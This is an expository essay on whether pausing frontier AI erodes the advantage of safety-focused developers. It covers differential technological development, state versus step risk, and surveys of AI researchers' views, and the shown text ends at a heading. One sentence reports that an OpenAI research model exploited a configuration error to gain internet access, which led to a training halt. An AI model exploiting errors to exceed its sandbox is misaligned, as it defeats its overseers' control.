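# Who gains most from early AI: safety-focused developers, other actors, and the effect of a pause

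## The argument and its three premises

For several years, researchers, officials and some staff at artificial intelligence (AI) companies have debated whether to slow the development of more capable models, mainly because safety research, security and law lag behind what the models can do. Some people who share that worry object to slowing down because they believe that those who most want AI to go well are unusually common among its builders and first users, so early AI strengthens careful people more than others. In their view, a pause wastes this advantage by letting less careful actors catch up.

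A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Two American examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of a rival, measured either in capability (how much better its models are today) or in calendar time (how long the rival will take to match them). One measure can change without the other. If the rival's progress slows by half, a capability gap that would have taken six months to close takes twelve.

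Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the amount of work a person or group can do, so an uplift of 1.15 means 15 percent more work in the same hours. People and organisations are "safety-focused" if preventing large-scale harm from AI is one of their main aims, whether or not they succeed.

A pause is a halt to the training or release of more capable models. One developer can pause alone, a government can halt work across a country, or all the leading developers can stop together. A slowdown reduces the pace of this work without halting it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down" more broadly, to include shifting effort from riskier work to other work and halting particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety.

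### The argument in steps

Its defenders would put it roughly like this:

1. Safety-focused people hold a larger share of the building and early use of AI than they hold of science, business and government at large.
2. AI raises the capacity of whoever has it. Those who have it first gain research output, money, expertise and influence sooner than others, and while they stay ahead their share of all capacity is larger than it would be without AI.
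3. When the front stops moving, those behind it keep going. Rival developers train models as good as the leaders', and slower users learn to work with tools that early users already know.
4. A pause therefore costs more than the delay to products and medical discoveries that everyone can see. It also gives back part of the share that safety-focused people had gained.

That conclusion is fairly modest, because someone can accept all four steps and still favour a pause if the time it gains is worth more than the share it gives up.

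Step 3 rests on an assumption about how early users stay ahead. Even without a pause, others catch up as any given model gets cheaper, spreads and attracts imitators. Early users stay ahead only if they get a newer model before everybody else has the old one. A pause deprives them of that newer model, but they lose less if followers need the leaders' new models to advance. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes that case for Chinese companies, comparing them to cyclists who lose some of their shelter when the rider in front slows down.

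### Who has made the argument

Parts of the argument were circulating before Grace wrote. One of the objections to slowing down that she collected comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that criticism of AI progress would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones would get there first. His mechanism differs slightly from the catch-up in step 3, since careful companies fall behind because they are the ones who listen to the criticism.

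A comment under Grace's essay comes closer to stating the whole argument. It is apparently by Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years. Shulman had remarked that even at the few companies with a serious safety effort, the powerful staff seemed very keen to race for the lead. When another reader asked why, he listed reasons such staff could give. One was that if democracies gave up AI unilaterally, a lasting Chinese dictatorship might be a greater danger than AI turning against humanity.

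Another reason on the list concerned domestic competitors. Shulman wrote that some companies can correctly point to signs that they care more than others about safety or altruistic aims, such as control by a non-profit board or the share of staff who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). By advancing AI themselves, these companies will have far more expertise, money and other resources to promote those aims later. People who stay out may lack funds and research influence when these matter most. His example was OpenAI, then reportedly valued at over $20 billion. He quoted its charter, in which the company said that policy work and safety advocacy would be insufficient unless it was also at the cutting edge of AI.

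Shulman was mostly reporting this argument rather than stating his own view. He called the arguments "pretty credible", especially for someone who puts the risk of AI disempowering humanity low and who ranks high in responsibility within the industry. He also listed money, fame and the appeal of a big discovery among the motives. A reader thanked him for a "steelman", meaning the strongest version of a view that the speaker need not hold. Shulman's own picture of the industry fits poorly with step 1, because he thought that most AI companies, and most people working at them, did not take the risk seriously and gave it almost no resources.

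A commenter under the forum post *openai deepmind anthropic etc should shut down* puts step 1 much more strongly, saying that believers in AI risk lead the major companies and that quite a few of them founded those companies as a plan to prevent extinction, when talk of human-level AI was close to taboo. But the commenter draws nearly the opposite lesson, that if starting such companies took unusual convictions, closing them would produce fewer replacements than people fear. That inference looks weaker now that the industry attracts investors for ordinary reasons of profit, but it shows that step 1 can be used to argue for either side.

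In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned step 3 into a limit on how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that if they slow by more than the lead US companies have over authoritarian regimes, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian finds this limit hard to apply because nobody Qian asked in Washington could say clearly how far ahead would be far enough. If the answer is always "further", the limit rules out any slowdown.

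Amodei also has a strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", that depends much less on having a lead. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are workable and then to make competitors copy them. For instance, Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, distinguishes this strategy from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and points out that a company can pursue it from second or joint first place. A short pause would therefore take away little of the influence that safety-focused developers have by example.

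### Three factors to test

The argument depends on three quantities: how over-represented safety-focused people are among early builders and users of AI, how much AI helps them compared with others, and how long the difference lasts.

Let *s* be the share of all capacity that safety-focused people would hold without AI, *u* their average uplift and *v* everyone else's. Their share with AI is *su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*v*). Dividing that by *s* gives their relative advantage:

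R = *u* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*v*)

When R is above 1, safety-focused people gain more than others. If they are a small group, R is close to *u*/*v*. The averages *u* and *v* depend on how much of each group's capacity belongs to early users, since everyone else has an uplift of 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety-focused people hold 5 percent of capacity without AI:

| Case | Early users among safety-focused people | Early users among others | Uplift for safety-focused early users | Uplift for other early users | Safety-focused share with AI | R |
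|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start, equal uplift | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 | 7.6% | 1.53 |
| Head start, lower uplift | 60% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 | 4.7% | 0.93 |
| Others have caught up | 60% | 60% | 3 | 3 | 5.0% | 1.00 |

Over-representation alone is not enough to support the argument. In the top row, threefold over-representation raises the safety-focused group's share by only about half, because many people on both sides are not yet using AI. In the middle row, the same over-representation leaves the group slightly worse off than it would be without AI, because the tools suit its work less well.

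The bottom row is the one that matters for a pause. Safety-focused people get exactly as much done there as in the top row, but they have a smaller share of the total capacity. Whether that hurts them depends on what they need the capacity for. Share is what counts when they are competing for customers, staff or influence over a government. But a research problem doesn't get harder because other people have better tools, unless those people use them to build something dangerous sooner, which a pause is supposed to prevent.

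Evidence on each factor is uneven. Early access is narrow. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and that far fewer people run coding agents. It also reports that OpenAI first offered its model Sol as a restricted preview to trusted partners and selected organisations. This does not show that people who get access early care more about safety than those who get it later.

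The best-known experiments on uplift count against the argument. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, aliximas reviews controlled studies in which AI helped less experienced or weaker workers most. In one of them, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average and by 30 to 35 percent among the less experienced, while the top fifth gained almost no speed and lost a little quality. If safety researchers are mostly skilled specialists, the same pattern would give them less uplift than the average user gets. But customer support is very different from research, so the result may well not carry over.

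StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's rough estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An advantage that depends on a developer's lead is therefore short-lived unless the developer keeps renewing it or turns it into something durable, such as money or trained staff. The advantage's value also depends on who is leading, and an unusually cautious group of early leaders may come to look more ordinary as the field grows, partly through regression to the mean.

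### People and technologies

This argument concerns who gains from early AI. The related idea of differential technological development concerns which technologies come first, and aims to bring protective ones sooner and dangerous ones later. The two often appear together in debates about pausing, but either can hold without the other. A safety-focused developer may spend its extra capacity on a more capable model, so that developer gains but the dangerous technology comes sooner. A company with no particular interest in safety may help defenders by selling a tool that finds flaws in software.

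Anthropic now has a rule that restricts early use of its frontier models by type of research rather than by who does it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it immediately for alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which describes the rule, is sceptical because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Still, the rule is meant to ensure that safety research gets the new model first, which a head start for safety-focused people does not guarantee.

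Grace raises a related doubt, arguing that it is futile for safety-minded developers to win a race if they don't know how to make their systems safe enough. Their extra capacity lowers risk only if they can use it to make their systems safe enough before those systems become dangerous.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

When Grace wrote, a pause by a leading developer was mostly hypothetical. In 2026 it happened several times. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for new rules (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,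 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He described six weeks as very substantial in so close a race.

Senior people at competing companies have also asked for the means to slow down. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, among the signatories, and quotes Anthropic's statement that its chief executive also signed. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules and regards slowing down as a danger in itself. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a Treasury official says, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

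## How the order in which technologies arrive changes risk

Arguments about a pause are mostly about how fast AI should advance, while differential technological development is about the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002, and most later writing on it starts from his work.

### Bostrom's principle

*Existential Risks* is Bostrom's paper on events that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future. He thinks nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does limited damage. But one breach could be fatal if the technology is a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, which was a prominent fear when the paper was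 written.

He argues that people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and possibly the order in which they appear, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce hazards from other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms), it means deploying defences before many independent powers have the means to attack, since a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain.

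Some developments help attack and defence equally. Bostrom calls these neutral for security, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case they improve it by increasing those countries' superiority over potential enemies. The case for keeping safety-focused developers ahead is similar, but it concerns companies rather than countries.

In the same paper, Bostrom favours developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) early. He argues that it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying machines and adequate defences against them, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the situation worse. He also suspects that few people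 today would count work on superintelligence as a protective technology.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the more general point that a technology's impact depends on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding and other policies can change those circumstances. The web page *Differential technology development* reproduces the passage.

Steering technology can be worthwhile even if people eventually invent whatever is possible, because the order of invention still matters. Sandberg argues this in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that surveys past attempts to control technology, though he takes the idea of inevitable invention seriously. He says nothing obvious prevented people from inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and that if they had, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics. The same technologies would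 still have arrived, but far fewer people would have died.

### Risk-sensitive innovation and d/acc

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, turn the principle into advice for those who fund and regulate research. They look at how the technologies in a whole portfolio affect one another. Sometimes it makes sense to delay or halt a risk-increasing technology, and to advance defensive, safety or substitute technologies ahead of others. Sandberg, who worked on an earlier version of the paper, explains the terms:

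- A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself so that it does less harm. Carbon capture does this for a coal plant, and so does a code lock on a nuclear weapon.
- A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one as it is and reduces the harm it can do. Vaccines against an engineered virus would be an example.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

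The boundaries between categories of technology are loose. Sandberg classifies seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies, although they are parts of the car. The classification matters little as long as the technology reduces risk.

Sandbrink et al. use low-emission energy as their model case. People deliberately developed solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because those fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Early panels could not compete on price. But Sandberg reports that the price per module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to about 11 percent of the starting price. Early buyers and research funders therefore brought forward the date at which solar power could compete. This did not require banning coal first, although much of the damage had already been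 done by the time the substitute arrived.

People can reduce risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive only if they can foresee, or at least identify, what a technology will do, and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Sandberg's survey of bans shows a mixed record on timing, and none of the bans he reviews was completely effective. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in a 1995 protocol, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them has stayed low. American attempts in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption largely failed, because code is easy to copy and many people wanted it.

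Frontier AI has features of both groups. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and facilities of that size are hard to hide. But demand is enormous, and no single body is in charge. According to the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, delay is also difficult unless one developer or a few coordinating developers lead the field.

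Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans. He writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. His example for AI is ASML, a Dutch company with a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that it could take others well over a decade to match these machines, and if he is right, even imperfect controls can cause a long delay.

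Speeding up a defence is usually easier than delaying a danger. A delay works only if every developer holds back, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the risk and go ahead. A useful defence needs only one willing funder. Sandberg adds that speeding up a defence is also easier politically, because researchers resist any threat to their funding but are excited by new money for a desirable technology.

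In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, based a variant on this accelerating half of the principle and called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration. He proposed investing heavily in technologies that favour defence, so that targets are prepared for attacks that use new technology. Barnett and Scher discuss d/acc as a remedy for a world much like today's, in which governments regulate AI lightly and developers release highly capable models for anyone to download.

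### State risk and step risk

Whether delay helps depends on the kind of risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) borrows a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book. A state risk builds up for as long as some condition lasts, like the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, or of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. A step risk arises only once, at a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

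If a state carries a yearly chance *r* of disaster, the chance of disaster over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*, which rises with every extra year spent in that state. A step risk, such as the risk of crossing an unsafe bridge, does not grow with waiting. Delaying the crossing by a year does not change the chance of collapse unless someone repairs the bridge in the meantime.

Creating superintelligence is a step risk, but if it goes well it may end many state risks. If a successful transition ends them all, the total chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *p*), where *r* is the yearly risk of disaster from state risks and *p* is the risk of the transition after *T* years of preparation. Waiting one more year then lowers the total if the extra preparation cuts *p* by more than roughly *r*.

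McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. For natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, he used the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. If natural risks were the only other dangers, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as it added.

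Human-made dangers weaken the case for delay more than natural ones do. McAleese worries particularly about future biotechnology and nanotechnology, which an aligned superintelligence could help to control. On his figures, delay stops reducing overall risk once a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 percent of risk from everything else. He admits that his estimates for AI are very uncertain. If a year of research reduces AI risk by only a tenth as much as he supposes, the reduction is still far larger than the yearly risk from asteroids, but it may not be larger than the risk from engineered pandemics.

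By 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with AI's step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of part of the book, gives this as a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. His 2002 paper had leaned towards getting superintelligence early. The principle is compatible with both positions, so it cannot settle how fast AI should progress without estimates of both kinds of risk.

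One argument against delaying AI rests on the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents nearly all planets from producing civilisations visible from afar. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity and is not AI, waiting is riskier than it looks. But the obstacle may just as well lie in the distant past, for example in the origin of life.

### Order and speed in a worked example

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and the defence against it arrives in year 12. The chance of disaster is 1 percent a year between those dates and zero afterwards. The two unprotected years are a short-lived state risk, with a total chance of disaster of 1 − 0.99², or about 2.0 percent. The table shows what happens when the dates move.

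| Case | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years | 2.0% |
| Defence one year earlier | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year | 1.0% |
| Everything at half speed | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years | 3.9% |
| Everything at double speed | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year | 1.0% |
| Double speed, defence waits for institutions | Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 years | 6.8% |
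| Half speed, defence waits only for institutions | Year 20 | Year 12 | None | 0% |

Bringing the defence forward by one year halves the risk. Running everything at half speed nearly doubles it, because the gap between the danger and the defence doubles. People get ten more years before the danger appears, but unless they use those years differently, they are exposed for longer.

The half-speed result assumes that the yearly chance of disaster stays at 1 percent. That is reasonable if the danger comes from malicious people, whose number does not fall when laboratories slow down. But if the danger comes from accidents, and half as many experiments a year mean a 0.5 percent yearly chance, the total risk over four years is 2.0 percent, the same as at full speed.

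The double-speed case looks attractive only because it assumes the defence speeds up too, and many defences cannot. A new vaccine needs trials and a health service to deliver it, and a rule on dangerous research needs a legislature and inspectors. If these institutions will be ready in year 12 however fast research moves, doubling the speed of technology widens the gap between the danger and the defence from two years to seven. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a more extreme thought experiment, in which the science and technology of 1925 to 2025 arrive in a single decade. Penicillin and the atomic bomb would appear within a few years of each other, but treaty negotiations and court cases could not be expected to run ten times faster.

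Slowing down helps in that situation, but only up to a point. Suppose that at normal speed the danger arrives in year 10 and the technical part of the defence is ready in year 11, while the institutional part is ready in year 12 at any speed. The defence is then complete two years after the danger arrives. Slowing all technology by about 8 percent makes both parts ready together and cuts the gap to about 1.1 years. With further slowing, the technical part finishes last and the gap widens. At half speed the danger arrives in year 20 and the technical part is ready in year 22, so the gap is two years again.

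An online exchange titled *Do you think fast progress is dangerous?* contains much the same disagreement. Its author argues for fast progress because seat belts would have saved thousands of lives if they had come ten years earlier. A reader replies that not all inventions are like seat belts, and that the problem was that cars got decades ahead of car safety. The author thinks one technology rarely gets far ahead of the rest, because innovation in one field spills over into others. He gives the Romans' lack of a Manhattan Project as an example. He may be right about whole fields, but the history of the car suggests that spillovers can take decades to produce even a simple protection.

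The order in which technologies arrive can therefore be changed separately from their speed. A general slowdown delays every technology without changing the order, and can lengthen the period of exposure to risk. A pause on training more capable AI models partly changes the order, because work on security, law and biological defences can continue during the pause. The pause helps less if that work needs the models whose training has stopped.

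### Weak points of the theory

Some defences cannot be developed before the technology they guard against. Nobody could have tested seat belts before there were cars. Similarly, McAleese notes that many alignment experiments need actual AI models, and that work on the wrong type of model may turn out to be less relevant. Suppose the defence in the example always takes two years to develop once researchers have the dangerous technology. Postponing the technology then postpones the defence too, and the gap stays at two years. The level of danger during those two years can still change, and it depends partly on who has the technology.

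The theory of sequence most strongly supports keeping safety-focused developers in front in this case. If only one careful developer has the technology for those two years, and the yearly chance of disaster is 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the total risk falls from 2.0 percent to 0.4 percent. But the developer needs a lead as long as the research takes, and has to use that time to develop the defence. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a defence that takes two years to develop would come far too late.

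A lead can also keep rivals from using a dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the state that is behind is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderately hostile, that state deploys the technology only if it catches up, so the risk rises when it does. Few would call the rivalry between the United States and China in AI mild, so it is uncertain how far the result applies there.

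Some technologies serve both attack and defence. People often shorten Bostrom's principle to a preference for defensive over offensive technology, and Nielsen shows that this sometimes gives little guidance. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. A country can use vaccines aggressively by denying them to an enemy. Some see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms that individuals could carry out on their own. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

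Nielsen finds that well-informed people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, yet disagree about which side they obviously fall on. He worries about this because funders increasingly use the category to decide what to support. A comment under *Beyond Defensive Technology* adds that a technology can upset the balance of power without being clearly offensive or defensive, and that either the strong or the weak may benefit. The category still has some use. Nielsen regards flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear cases, and for the rest he recommends repeated checks by independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds.

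A general-purpose AI model is a hard case because the same model may help one person repair software and another break into it. Sandberg says the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. When nobody can separate the protective technology from the dangerous one, the remaining option is to change the order in which people get access to the model or the order in which they put it to different uses. For example, a developer can let software maintainers use a new model to look for flaws in their software before it sells the model to everyone else, which gives defenders a head start.

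The effects of a new technology are often hard to predict. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers later used it to build stealth bombers. Sandberg gives both examples but thinks prediction is sometimes possible. It is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with research that makes a dangerous virus spread more readily, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. AI has often improved along fairly smooth trends, so some misuse is predictable, and Sandberg's examples are scams and disinformation. But new models spread quickly, which leaves less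 time to learn from what people do with them.

Finally, a defence may never arrive or may only partly work. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an internationally coordinated halt, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. In the example, if the defence in year 12 only reduces the yearly chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the fifty years after it arrives carry a risk of about 9.5 percent, nearly five times the risk of the original gap. Bringing such a defence forward by a year would remove only a small part of the total risk.

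This is an argument against relying on defence alone, as d/acc tends to do. It is much weaker against Bostrom's original principle, which always included slowing the dangerous technology, and against Sandbrink et al., who also count on safety technologies and substitutes. Bostrom discussed a case of this kind in 2002, in which destructive self-copying machines are much easier to build than a reliable defence against them. He concluded that the world would have to keep the underlying technology from spreading until countermeasures were in place, with temporary limits on its use, close monitoring and, if persuasion failed, force.

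## Who builds and uses AI first

Whether safety-focused people are over-represented among AI's builders and early users depends on which wider population they are compared with. By a rough 2025 estimate, about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and other non-technical work. That is about one person in seven million, so compared with the world population, a company of 4,000 would have far more than its share if it employed just one of them.

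Almost any AI company would pass such a test. For an argument about pausing, it is more useful to compare the leaders with the rival developers and slower users who would gain ground while the leaders paused.

Many more people worry about AI than work on it. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reproduces a 2026 poll in which 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If worry were enough to make someone safety-focused, AI developers might be no more safety-focused than the public. But AI ranked only about 22nd of 39 issues in importance to those voters, so few of them are likely to be safety-focused.

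### Heads of AI companies

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists who signed it at each leading company. The heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) signed, along with several of their co-founders. Two co-founders of xAI also signed. xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, is not on the list, but he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014 and in 2024 put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 percent.

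Heads of the large technology firms have mostly taken the opposite view. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI reaching human level. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google said that year that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Most of these remarks were made before 2025, when models could do much less, and some of the speakers may have changed their minds.

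The contrast is clear, but the two groups overlap. Google owns DeepMind, so Hassabis works for Pichai, who said at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Meta trains its own models, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips that the specialised companies use. If "builders" includes every company whose decisions determine how fast AI advances, their leaders seem much less uniformly worried.

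The rivals who might catch up during a pause also differ in how much concern they express about extreme risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of Meta and Alibaba rarely address these risks. But Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. That goes well beyond what the American executives signed in 2023. The head of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, rarely speaks in public, but this is poor evidence of what he thinks because Beijing reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval.

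Executives may also have other motives for their statements. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for restraint and Altman and Musk had quickly agreed, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be deeply suspicious of any request for an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes him saying it sounded like "moat digging", meaning that the companies wanted barriers against challengers. There are legal motives as well, since a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to disclose its risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones (Fortune, 2026).

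The main reply to the cynical reading is that the heads of the largest technology firms would also have talked about extinction if it were good for business, but most of them played down the risk. thezvi adds that AI companies discourage their own staff from discussing the subject, which would make little sense if the warnings were marketing. Some of the warnings also predate the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

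Altman's later statements are harder to interpret. In late 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be disastrous for American leadership. In 2026 he again supported restraint. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but he sounded least worried when OpenAI had the most to lose from regulation.

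The public record shows that the heads of the specialised companies took extinction seriously earlier and more openly than most other technology executives. It is weaker evidence that preventing extinction is one of their main aims. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, yet few people in AI safety regard xAI as a careful developer. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but Wiblin criticises it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for circulating a draft law that would make dangerous training very hard to stop.

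### The wider research field

AI companies hire mostly from the wider field of machine learning, so the views of researchers in that field are a natural baseline for those of company staff. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10 percent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 professional contacts and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. About 66 percent of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

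Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, both before and after reading one of four short passages about AI. Many of them turned out to know little about the ideas that safety researchers use every day:

| Idea | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
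|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

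Twenty-one percent knew of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, though the paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

Despite this unfamiliarity with the ideas, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. These averages are based on very few people. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 86 people who stated their job, which would mean 14 in industry and 8 in AI safety.

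Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, though the evidence for that is thin. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. That correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI read about it. Reading a passage about AI risk barely changed people's views, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

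Estimates of how many researchers are worried depend heavily on the question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and a further 4.0 percent named the alignment or control of AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent) and misuse (9.9 percent). The share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. In another large survey, which Field cites, roughly 40 percent of AI researchers gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10 percent chance.

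These results are compatible, because someone can think catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about fraud this year. For the argument about pausing, a person's greatest worry is probably a better indicator of their main aim than their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Inside AI companies, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Judged by greatest worry, the stricter measure, safety-focused people are a small minority of the field, and their share is no larger in industry as a whole than in universities.

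Surveys of AI safety leaders give a very different picture, because nearly everyone in them is already convinced of the risk. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The organisers acknowledged that such a group probably leans towards concern, and a critic complained that they had chosen guests partly for agreeing with one cluster of views. Even so, individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The survey indicates what leaders in the field think, but not how common their views are among people who build AI.

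### Staff at the frontier developers

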